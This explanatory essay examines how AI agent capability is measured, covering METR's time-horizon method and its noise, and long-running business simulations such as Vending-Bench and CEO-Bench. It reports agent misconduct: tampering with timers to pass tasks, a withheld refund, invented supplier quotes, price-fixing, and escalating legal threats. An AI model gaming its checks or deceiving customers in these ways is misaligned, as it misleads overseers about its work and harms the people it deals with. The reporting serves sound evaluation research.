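METR starts with a set of tasks. The version it used for much of 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take humans from a second to more than 20 hours. Each task is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score. *The latest AI scaling graph*, by Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, describes one of the longest, which is to write software that matches payments from different time zones and currencies without processing any twice. The instructions run to 3,000 words, and human experts took an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes.

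METR then times people on the tasks. According to its paper *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents, and has them work as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. If nobody has tried a task, or everyone who tried it failed, a researcher estimates the time.

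To test a model, METR first tries it on a small practice set of tasks to choose a suitable harness and fix any technical faults. It then runs the agent on the full set, typically six to eight times per task, with a limit on time and on the amount of text the model may produce. Each run either passes or fails.

Agents sometimes pass a task without doing the work. An agent asked to make a program faster might tamper with the timer instead. METR searches for such cases with keywords, language models and manual checks. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide whether to change their scores.

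Finally, METR fits a curve that relates success to task length. METR gives the equation in a March 2026 analysis of its own method. In slightly different notation, it is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

where

- $p$ is the predicted probability that the model completes the task;
- $t$ is the time the task takes a person;
- $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon, since $p$ is one half when $t = h$;
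- $\beta$ is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

This has the same form as the equation behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, but Epoch infers a benchmark's difficulty from the models' scores, whereas METR measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to complete it. METR then chooses the values of $h$ and $\beta$ that make the model's record of passes and failures most likely. It reduces the weight of each task in a large family of similar tasks, so that 16 variants of one problem together count four times as much as a single task rather than 16 times.

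Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours, and each doubling of task length lowers its log-odds of success by 0.6. (Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. They are 0 at 50% and about 1.39 at 80%.) Raising the success rate from 50% to 80% takes 1.39/0.6, or about 2.3 halvings of task length, which makes the task about five times shorter. The 80% horizon is therefore about 3.2 hours. The same curve gives a prediction for any other length:

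| Human working time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 99% |
| 30 minutes | 95% |
| 3.2 hours | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 64 hours | 23% |

Real models can have a much shallower slope. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Both figures come from the same runs, and either could have been used in a headline.

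Because one curve has to fit every task, failures on easy tasks can also affect the estimate for hard ones. In a March analysis, METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The changed results were strictly better, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without the easy failures, the best-fitting curve was steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to just over two hours.

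### What the hours refer to

The hours in a 16-hour horizon are human working time, not the time an agent can run unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a piece of code in one go.

Repeating a task does not make it a longer task. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each take one. Its model of a long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier repairs can understand. Because its longer tasks contain chains of dependent decisions like these, the horizon comes closer to measuring sustained agency than any of the reasoning tests above. But all of these tasks end. In viability theory they are capture problems, and the agent has nothing to keep going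 after it finishes one.

A model that succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length may always complete some of them and always fail others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on the original tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour task may therefore be one that GPT-5 can do every time or one that it will never do, and a user can't tell which from the length alone.

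METR's human testers have never seen the software before, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or a freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who had worked on the same software for years would probably need less time. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can do an experienced employee's daily work. It also can't be assumed to hold in other fields, since METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all valuable work.

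### Running out of hard tasks

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which had 228 tasks instead of 170 and more than twice as many that take people at least eight hours. The new tasks changed the scores of models that had not themselves changed:

| Model | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 | 95% confidence interval (1.1) |
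|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 |

With the new tasks, estimated time horizons fell for older models and rose for newer ones, which made progress look faster. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 when measured from 2023, and from 109 to 89 when measured from 2024. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so part of the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks.

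To find a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. By early 2026, it was running short of tasks that the best models failed. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end would be about the same as Opus 4.5, and the upper end a twelvefold improvement in under three months. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it" (quoted in Lee, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026). Cotra, who also works at METR, added in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the human completion times were more often guesses for the long tasks. People had been timed on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

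METR's March analysis shows that the estimate for Opus 4.6 depended heavily on a few tasks. Removing the public tasks, about 15% of the total, lowers the horizon from 11 hours and 59 minutes to 7 hours and 11 minutes. The drop comes almost entirely from the five tasks in RE-Bench, a collection of machine-learning research problems. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one task that Opus 4.5 had failed every time. On three others, the success rate rose from between 25% and 50% to at least 86%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, which would have contaminated the results, and Opus 4.6 is unusually good at this type of problem in general. METR found the scores legitimate and took the episode mainly as a sign of how noisy the measure is.

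METR also corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March, and the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. In May it added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. None of METR's tasks took more than 30 hours, so any horizon longer than that came from extending the curve beyond the data.

### When the agent cheats

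Another weakness of time horizons is that they can depend heavily on how evaluators treat cheating. In June 2026, METR reported 50% horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours under three ways of treating the model's cheating.

For example, suppose an agent makes ten runs on tasks that take people 16 hours. It succeeds honestly in three, fails honestly in three and cheats in four. Counting the cheating runs as failures gives a success rate of 30%, leaving them out gives 50%, and counting them as successes gives 70%. With the slope of 0.6 from the earlier example, these rates imply horizons of about 6, 16 and 43 hours.

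Counting cheating as failure is the right choice for a customer, who has no use for a program that only appears to be fast. But it may underestimate capability, because an agent that took a shortcut might also have been able to do the task properly. Leaving out the runs with cheating probably overestimates it, because if the agent cheats mainly when it is stuck, the tester is discarding runs that would otherwise have been failures. Counting cheating as success measures how well the agent obtains a passing score, which is a real and worrying skill but a different one from software engineering.

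So a low figure is the safest guide to what Sol will deliver, but it can't rule out a higher capability. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. Two of them are also far beyond the longest task in the set, where small changes in the scores cause very large changes in the horizon. It would be better to make tasks harder to cheat on, or to rerun them after closing the loophole, which would show whether the agent can do the work.

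### Clean tasks and few people

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the measure reveals "almost nothing" about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. He first objects that the tasks are unrealistic, and METR's own researchers give him some support. Kwa and colleagues listed five systematic differences between their tasks and real ones. For example, a program must be able to score the result, which leaves less room for open-ended work and sensible value judgments. The agent never has to cooperate or compete with other agents. Few tasks require it to use a limited resource efficiently, and very few punish a mistake.

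These omissions are serious if the goal is to measure sustained agency. A 20-hour programming task with no budget and no lasting penalty for a mistake tests memory and persistence, but it leaves out much of what makes a business hard to run.

METR accepts most of this. It calls its tasks much "cleaner" than paid work and reports that agents did worse on messier ones. In a follow-up study, agents' performance also fell substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds that the tasks AI agents reliably complete inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than METR-style estimates would suggest. The horizon is therefore a poor estimate of how long a task one can hand to an agent in ordinary work. But Witkin's "almost nothing" goes too far. METR gave GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 the same tasks, and Opus 4.5's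 horizon was about 90 times as long. The newer model is plainly much better at a kind of work companies pay for.

Witkin also objects that the human times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. METR describes its testers as skilled professionals, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities, so they are not typical workers. The small sample also makes the times less reliable. METR's March analysis estimated that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. A task that a researcher estimated at 12 hours could actually take 3.

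If METR's testers were all twice as slow as the people an employer has in mind, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time wouldn't change. Errors that grow with task length are worse, because they affect new models more than old ones. METR thinks its measurements have this problem. The longest recorded task times are probably overestimates on average, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its time was overestimated. Correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, although METR couldn't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

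In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus mainly objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar. He wrote it after Mythos Preview reached the limit of METR's tasks and some commentators were declaring that AI had outgrown measurement. Marcus pointed out that there was still plenty of room to measure progress at 80% success and more at 95%, and that unreliability has been the central problem of generative AI.

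METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, including very short ones. The measurement would also be fragile, because one broken task in every hundred would account for all the failures that a 99% success rate allows. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow the same trend.

That answers a question about growth, but Marcus was asking about level. In the worked example, the model with a 16-hour horizon reaches 99% only on tasks of about five minutes. Whether that is good enough depends on the job. Someone who can easily check an agent's work may accept a 50% success rate, but someone who can't will want a much higher one. METR's human times also leave out failed attempts, so the horizon doesn't show how a model's reliability compares with a person's.

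Marcus and Davis had raised a deeper objection in 2025. They praised the care that went into the tasks but called the premise flawed, because METR measures a task's difficulty for a machine by how long it takes a person. The best reply, from METR's announcement of the 2025 paper, is that human time strongly predicts whether a model succeeds. This may be because agents struggled more with stringing actions together than with single steps. The next step would be to ask whether agents fail at a constant rate as a task goes on. Human time is evidently a useful measure of difficulty on average, but tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for a model. Among tasks that take people around two hours, GPT-5 always passed a third and always failed another third.

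### The update of November 2026

On November 20, METR published a successor, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its new tasks, known as TH2, address two of the complaints above. Some would take people far longer than anything in the old set, and others are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

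The horizon has continued to grow exponentially, doubling about every 3.6 months. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That estimate is rough and has no confidence interval.

News reports compared the new rate with an original doubling time of four months, which makes it look like a slight acceleration. But METR's original figure was about seven months, and its later figures vary with the starting year:

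| Measurement | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025, original tasks | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023, Time Horizon 1.1 | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024, Time Horizon 1.1 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 update | about 110 days | 10 times |

The new rate is much faster than the long-run trend but slower than the 89-day doubling time that METR reported in January. It is not evidence that progress sped up further during 2026. It also makes a sudden slowdown unlikely, at least on tasks of this kind.

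A rough check supports the figure. GPT-5 had a horizon of 214 minutes in August 2025, and Astra came out 13 months later. If Astra's horizon of a working week means 40 hours, the horizon grew elevenfold. That is about 3.5 doublings, or one every 3.7 months. The comparison mixes two sets of tasks and ignores the March correction, so the close agreement is partly luck.

The result of this calculation also depends heavily on the human times. If the tasks that Astra completes would take people 20 hours rather than 40, the doubling time becomes 5.2 months. An error of that size is quite possible. Timing three people on each of 30 week-long tasks would take 3,600 hours of skilled work, even if all of them finished, and METR had managed to time people on only five of its long tasks when "long" meant eight hours. As tasks get longer, time horizons depend more on estimates of how long people would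 need.

Cheating adds to the uncertainty. Horizons are comparable only when they come from the same tasks and the same rule for handling cheating. One way of handling cheating in Sol's runs gave a horizon of 71 hours on the old tasks. That is longer than the working week reported for Astra on the new tasks, but it doesn't show that Sol, the older model, is better.

METR also tested models' judgment, which its earlier tasks had mostly avoided, on work that matters for automating AI research. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of them useful. In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

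These results need some caution because a design that needed another day's work and a hopeless one could both be rated "not useful", and METR's researchers may have particular tastes in evaluations. Philosophical arguments have no answer key, so any score for rating them depends on whose judgment is the standard. Still, METR designs evaluations for a living, so it is well placed to recognise a good one. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long studied AI evaluation, welcomed the move toward more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

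The usual explanation is that developers train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and learns from the ones that succeed. This works well for code and mathematics because a program can check thousands of attempts an hour. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take a year to learn whether the choice was good, and people may still disagree. OpenAI's internal records also show uneven results, with its agents having a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing one kind of infrastructure code (*Research acceleration*, 2026).

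Judgment tasks also support Marcus and Davis's objection to using human time. Rating an argument might take a person 20 minutes, yet models that can finish week-long programming tasks still rate arguments worse than people do. Adding longer tasks to the scale will not reveal this kind of weakness, because the difficulty is knowing what a good answer looks like.

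## How do AI agents fare when they must run a business for months?

Evaluators can score open-ended work without an answer key by measuring how much money it makes. In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed giving an AI system $100,000 and asking it to make $1 million. According to Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated* (2023), the system would have to come up with a product, plan an online business, find a manufacturer and list the item for sale. The Decoder's *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test* reported that Suleyman called this ability "artificial capable intelligence". He expected a system to pass within two years.

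The test is easy to state but a poor way to measure anything. Most competent people couldn't multiply their money tenfold, and some of those who did would have been lucky. A single pass or fail also discards most of what the attempt could reveal, such as whether the system never found a supplier or ruined a thriving business in its tenth month. Researchers have since built simulated businesses that many agents can run from the same starting point. (Several models have multiplied their money more than tenfold in these simulations, but without a single real customer.)

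### One vending machine

Backlund and Petersson (2025), the founders of the AI agent testing company Andon Labs, chose about the simplest business they could for *Vending-Bench*. They wanted every step to be easy so that any difficulty would come from having to keep going.

The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a machine with 12 slots. It finds wholesalers with a search engine, orders by email, and waits a few days for delivery. Then it has to instruct a second AI agent, which stands in for a person on site and can stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies, using real information about each supplier. A formula determines how much customers buy, based on the price, the weather, the day, the month and the variety on offer.

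Each action advances the simulated clock by five minutes to five hours, and the agent can also skip to the next morning. It sees only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history but can save notes and look them up. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or sooner if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is net worth, which includes cash, money still in the machine, and unsold stock at its wholesale price.

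Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. For comparison, one person did the agent's job for five hours, with the same instructions and no practice, and reached day 67.

| | Mean net worth | Lowest net worth | Mean items sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 |
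| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 |

These models are long out of date, but the variation between their runs is still informative. Sonnet's average result was more than two and a half times the person's, but its net worth grew in only three of its five runs, and it sold nothing in at least one. The person thought they would have been very unlikely to go bankrupt, however many times they tried. That is only one person's opinion of their own abilities, but it's plausible for such a simple job.

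A weakness of the score is that an agent that gives up in the first fortnight can beat one that trades badly for much longer, because the first loses only a few daily fees. In the table, Sonnet's worst result, $476, is well above GPT-4o's average, although GPT-4o kept selling for about two months.

Backlund and Petersson also tested a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, with different opening balances and fees. Cutting the opening balance to $100 sharply reduced its sales, and raising the fee to $5 ended every run within 100 days. Removing the fee didn't increase sales, though it should have made the business easier to run. Without a regular bill to pay, the agent tended to skip days without doing anything.

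### How the agents broke down

Most of the breakdowns began with the same small misunderstanding about delivery times. A supplier's email would give the day an order was due. That morning, hours before the goods came, the agent would tell the on-site agent to stock the machine, and the on-site agent would report an error. Many of the agents treated the error as a disaster, when a person would have checked again later.

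In its shortest run, Sonnet declared the business closed after a couple of weeks, noticed that it was still being charged the $2 fee, and emailed the FBI to report a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku sent a supplier legal threats about goods that had already arrived, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. o3-mini typed out the names of its tools instead of calling them for about 1,300 messages. Models rarely recovered from such failures. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up on its business, but about 800 messages later it noticed the date of an old delivery email, restocked the machine and made some sales.

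Running out of memory does not seem to explain why the agents stop selling, even though old messages drop out of view once the 30,000 tokens are full. Backlund and Petersson compared the day each agent's memory filled with the day its sales stopped. Sonnet's memory filled on day 51 on average, and its sales stopped on day 102. Haiku stopped selling on day 8, long before its memory filled on day 32. Across nine models, the correlation between the two dates was only 0.17. In a separate experiment, GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory than with a smaller one.

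This is good evidence that a full memory doesn't trigger the breakdowns, and for models like Haiku it rules out lost messages as the main cause. It is weaker evidence about forgetting in general. When Sonnet stopped selling, it had been working for 51 days with only part of its history in memory, and the missing information could have affected its decisions at any point. Sonnet wrote a summary of each day's business in its notes but never read them.

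### Bigger businesses

Vending-Bench 2 runs for a simulated year. It adds suppliers who try to cheat the agent, deliveries that come late or not at all, and customers who demand refunds. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that the score is now the final money balance, averaged over five runs. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, after its release in February 2026, earned $8,017, ahead of Gemini 3 with $5,478 and GPT-5.2 with $3,591. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy could make about $63,000, nearly eight times Claude's result, though no one has earned that much.

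In an Arena version, several agents run competing machines. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 came first in a contest with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, with an average balance of $11,182. An agent's earnings in the Arena depend on its rivals, so that figure isn't comparable with Opus 4.6's.

Three other tests from 2026 extend the idea in different ways. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts the agent in charge of a software company with a million dollars and no customers. The agent has to set prices, buy advertising, fund research and negotiate with large clients while competitors improve and customers' tastes drift. It can't observe how satisfied customers are and must infer this from cancellations, complaints and a company database. It can also write programs to analyse the data and carry out its decisions.

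*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent run up to four online shops, with products and suppliers based on data from the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Tmall. It mainly adds repeated bargaining and fraud. About a quarter of the 576 suppliers are dishonest, and the agent can discover this about some of them only when the goods arrive faulty or incomplete.

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) also tests agents on vending, but with 20 machines in factories, offices and other places, all supplied from one warehouse. Stock can expire, and every visit to a machine costs 35 yuan, so the agent has to decide when restocking is worth the trip.

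| | Simulated time | Runs per model | Opening cash | Best model | Median model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO-Bench (16 models) | 500 days | 3 | $1,000,000 | $12.6 million (Claude Fable 5) | $57,000 |
| E-Commerce Bench (18 models) | 365 days | 5 | ¥100,000 | ¥1,431,000 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | ¥242,000 |
| AutoVend (5 models) | 180 days | 3 | ¥40,000 | ¥309,000 (GPT-6.1 Sol) | ¥134,000 |

The CEO-Bench figures are for each model's best run, whereas the figures for the other two tests are averages of all runs. GPT-5.6 Sol made $11.3 million in its best run of CEO-Bench but went bankrupt around day 190 in its other two runs, so its average is about $3.8 million. Even counting only best runs, the median model lost 94% of its money. Of all 48 runs, 25 ended in bankruptcy.

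Simple programs with no AI model did better than almost all of the agents. In CEO-Bench, a program that keeps its prices fixed and concentrates on a few groups of customers made $15.8 million, more than any agent. This comparison is a little unfair because Chen and colleagues tried many settings of the program in the simulator and reported the best, while the agents had no practice runs. AutoVend's comparison is fairer. Its program applies textbook formulas for managing stock and uses only information that the agents could also see. It finished with ¥211,000, more than four of the five models. The fifth, GPT-6.1 Sol, beat it in all three runs.

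### Four ways to score the same business

The final balance is the usual headline, but it leaves out how the business got there. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AHABENCH*, whose test includes a vending business based on Andon Labs' design, report several other measures. If $B_t$ is the balance at time $t$ and there are $T$ time steps, two of them are

$$\text{time average} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} B_t \qquad\qquad \text{maximum drawdown} = \max_{s \le t}\,(B_s - B_t)$$

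Cheng and colleagues calculate the time average from the profit to date, which is the current balance minus the starting balance. An agent scores higher on this measure if it makes money early. Maximum drawdown is the largest fall from any earlier peak. The fourth measure, survival, is whether the business avoided bankruptcy.

Suppose two agents report their balances at four points in the year:

| | First | Second | Third | Final | Average | Largest fall |
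|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 250 | 0 |
| Agent B | 500 | 600 | 100 | 400 | 400 | 500 |

Both agents survive and finish with 400, so neither survival nor the final balance separates them. B has the higher time average because it had more money for the first half of the year. A does better on drawdown because it never lost money, while B lost five sixths of its money between the second and third reports. An owner who wants to leave an agent alone for months should probably prefer A. However, drawdown doesn't measure how close an agent came to ruin. Both agents had 100 at their lowest point, when an unexpected bill for 150 would have closed either business.

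A drawdown of 500 would also mean little to a business with a million, so Fan and colleagues divide the largest fall by the peak value of the business. They count money that the shop has earned but not yet received, because a measure based on the bank balance alone would record a fall when an agent had only moved money between accounts.

Real results differ just as much between measures. In Cheng and colleagues' test, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro finished the year with an average profit of $495, but its profit averaged over the whole year was −$10 because it ran at a loss for months before recovering. The $495 average also hides large differences between runs. Two of the five runs went bankrupt with a loss of $500 each, so the other three must have made about $1,160 apiece. In a harder version with phishing emails and machine faults, Hy3 Preview made $1,555 on average but completed the year in only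 one run in five. The other runs ended early because the simulator stops any run in which the agent goes 20 days without a successful order.

An agent can easily survive by doing little. Qwen 3.7 Max avoided bankruptcy in all three of its CEO-Bench runs, but its best run still lost 63% of the opening money. GPT-5.6 Sol was much more likely to fail, but made 31 times as much in its best run.

A business can also finish with a high balance after it has stopped operating. In its best run, Sol had no customers left by day 420, and Claude Opus 4.8 lost all of its customers around the middle of the simulation, yet both finished with millions of dollars. Running the company down is sensible if nothing after day 500 counts, but an owner who expected to stay in business would have preferred Fable 5, which still had customers in the final week. The score would be closer to measuring viability, as defined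 earlier, if it included what the business was still worth at the end.

### Real customers

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs moved from simulation to a real business with Project Vend, in which Claude ran a small shop for real customers. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven vending machines the company later installed in the offices of AI companies and related firms. AI agents chose the products, prices and suppliers, and customers could request items over Slack, a workplace chat service. Andon Labs would place orders or restock the machine for a fee if an agent asked. The machines took in more than $14,000 but made no meaningful profit, even with regular help.

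In a further trial, in a newspaper's offices, one agent ran a large kiosk with $1,000 while a second managed it as chief executive. Futurism reported that purchases including a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish ruined the business.

Nobody could have predicted those purchases from the original Vending-Bench, where customers can only buy an item or leave it. Real customers can ask for things and argue about the price. But the customers in these trials weren't typical, since people who work for an AI company or a newspaper may enjoy testing what an AI shopkeeper will agree to. Nobody can repeat the trials with another model, so they are better for finding new kinds of failure than for comparing agents.

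### How far to trust a simulated market

When a language model plays the supplier, an agent may be able to use unrealistic promises to get terms that no wholesaler would accept. Chen and colleagues make this criticism of Vending-Bench. In E-Commerce Bench, fixed rules therefore decide every price and concession, and a language model only puts the decision into words. This prevents such manipulation, but it also means that an agent can't get better terms by making a good argument that might persuade a human supplier.

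Shi and colleagues went furthest in checking their simulated customers against real ones. Their simulation came within 0.7% of the total sales of 67 real machines over eight weeks. For a single machine in a single week, it was typically off by 47%, compared with 56% for assuming that sales would match the previous month's. However, they assumed how customers respond to price without checking it, and AutoVend's findings about which agents set good prices depend on that assumption.

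Market luck affects results less than one might expect. The results of AutoVend's simple program varied by about 1% across three versions of the simulated world, while Kimi K3's varied by 46% across three runs in the same version. Most of Kimi K3's variation must have come from the agent's inconsistency, which gives an owner as much reason to worry as a bad week for sales.

Fan and colleagues are right that differences in outcome on their test come entirely from the agent, because the market follows fixed rules. But an agent's result in one run may still be a poor guide to its next. GPT-5.5 went bankrupt in two of its five runs but came third, with an average of ¥702,000. If the bankrupt runs ended near zero, the other three averaged almost ¥1.2 million. Five runs are too few to show whether GPT-5.5 is better than Claude Opus 4.8, which averaged ¥498,000 and never went bankrupt.

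The harness can also change the result. Chen and colleagues wrote a simple harness that clears the agent's history every simulated week and keeps only a file of notes. When they instead ran Fable 5 in Claude Code and Sol in Codex, their developers' coding harnesses, both models took far fewer actions per day and did worse. Chen and colleagues suspect that instructions written for software engineering caused this. They also rejected an open-source harness called Pi because it didn't manage 500 days of history reliably, while Shi and colleagues used Pi for all of AutoVend. A model's rank could therefore differ between the two tests because of the harness alone.

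### Profit that an owner would forbid

Vending-Bench 2 tells its agents to do whatever it takes to maximise the bank balance, and some have taken that instruction literally. When a customer asked for a refund for an expired chocolate bar, Opus 4.6 agreed to pay and then didn't, reasoning that "every dollar matters". TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reported that in the Arena, Opus 5 invented competitors' quotes when bargaining with suppliers and took part in price-fixing schemes. It recognised at one point that price-fixing might break US antitrust law, but later made similar proposals. Across six runs it paid customers $8.54. It also broke 11 price truces, which may have benefited customers, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3.

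The balance therefore reflects a model's propensities as well as its capability. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found none of the deception or power-seeking that the company had seen in other recent Claude models, but also much lower earnings. Opus 4.8 may have earned less because it was more honest, but it may also have been weaker in some respects, as it did worse on Blueprint-Bench 2, another of the company's tests. Two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Fable 5 had moved back toward the earlier behavior, this time making excuses to itself as it went along.

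The agents were told to do whatever it takes, so it is hard to say how they would behave for an ordinary employer. Their profits clearly overstate what an honest business would have earned. A tester could rerun the same agents with an explicit ban on lying, price-fixing and withholding refunds. If the agents obeyed, the drop in profit would show how much of the score had depended on those practices.

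### What separate tasks would miss

Almost every step in running these businesses is easy. In E-Commerce Bench, 72% of all tool calls were for shipping orders, listing stock, withdrawing money and moving to the next day. Most of the agents would probably pass if tested on each of these tasks separately.

Such a test couldn't show whether an agent withdraws its money in time. Customers' payments spend nine days in escrow, then sit in an online wallet until the agent moves them to the bank. An agent goes bankrupt after ten overdrawn mornings in a row. Across all 90 runs, agents were overdrawn on 177 mornings, and on 66 of them the wallet already held enough to cover the shortfall, but the agent hadn't transferred it.

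Separate tasks also can't show whether an agent learns from its past dealings, because each task starts afresh. Of the 1,141 deals that agents struck with dishonest suppliers, 943 involved a supplier and product that the same agent dealt with at least twice. Sixteen of the 18 models bargained less well in the second half of the year than in the first. Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, which is made by Fan and colleagues' employer, Alibaba, improved the most on its own earlier prices. In AutoVend, GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send four units of a product to each of four machines when the warehouse held only three. It corrected the mistake, then repeated it five days later.

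Some failures appear early, and a short trial would catch many of them at much lower cost. GPT-5.5 went bankrupt twice in E-Commerce Bench, both times on day 17, before it had received any revenue. When Chen and colleagues shortened CEO-Bench to 50 days, every model they tested still finished with less cash than it started with, although a new company may need more than 50 days to recover what it spends on finding customers.

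A slow decline is harder to catch. In the version of Cheng and colleagues' vending test without phishing or faults, Kimi K2.6 earned $5.89 a day over the first 90 days and GPT-5.4 earned $5.69. Over the last 90 days of the year, Kimi averaged $2.86 a day, as it waited more and restocked less, while GPT-5.4 averaged $7.67. After a three-month trial, an owner would have had a slight reason to choose Kimi.

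## Does skill at reasoning predict success over long stretches of work?

A reasoning test costs far less to run than a simulated year of business, so it would be convenient if the test could replace the simulation. It might, because long work consists of short steps, and an agent that gets fewer steps wrong should last longer. But long work may also need something that short problems don't test. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, has speculated that AI systems lack long-term coherence, and Backlund and Petersson designed Vending-Bench to measure that coherence. They also cite a METR finding that extra time improves language models' results much less than people's.

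### How errors add up

Suppose an agent gets each step of a job right 99% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the job. If errors are independent, its chance of completing a 100-step job is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned this calculation around to find how long a job an agent can take on. If $p$ is the accuracy per step and $s$ is the required chance of success, the longest job, in steps, is

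$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

When accuracy is already high, small gains make a large difference:

| Accuracy per step | Chance of 100 correct steps | Longest job at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 steps |
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 steps |

Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one correct answer on a 100-question test, but it lets an agent complete jobs ten times as long. Scores on short tests can therefore level off while the length of work that agents can do keeps growing exponentially. This is a good reason to expect accurate reasoning to help with long work. It also means that most reasoning tests have too few questions to measure the accuracy that long work needs. FrontierMath Tier 4, for example, has 43 problems, which is too few to distinguish 99% accuracy from 99.9%.

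Suppose the agent still gets 1% of steps wrong but catches and repairs nine in ten of those errors before they do any harm. Only one step in 1,000 then stays wrong, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Making a tenth as many errors in the first place would have the same effect. Recovery can therefore matter as much as accuracy, but a test that grades only final answers doesn't measure it separately. Uncorrected errors still accumulate over longer tasks, so the same agent has only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps.

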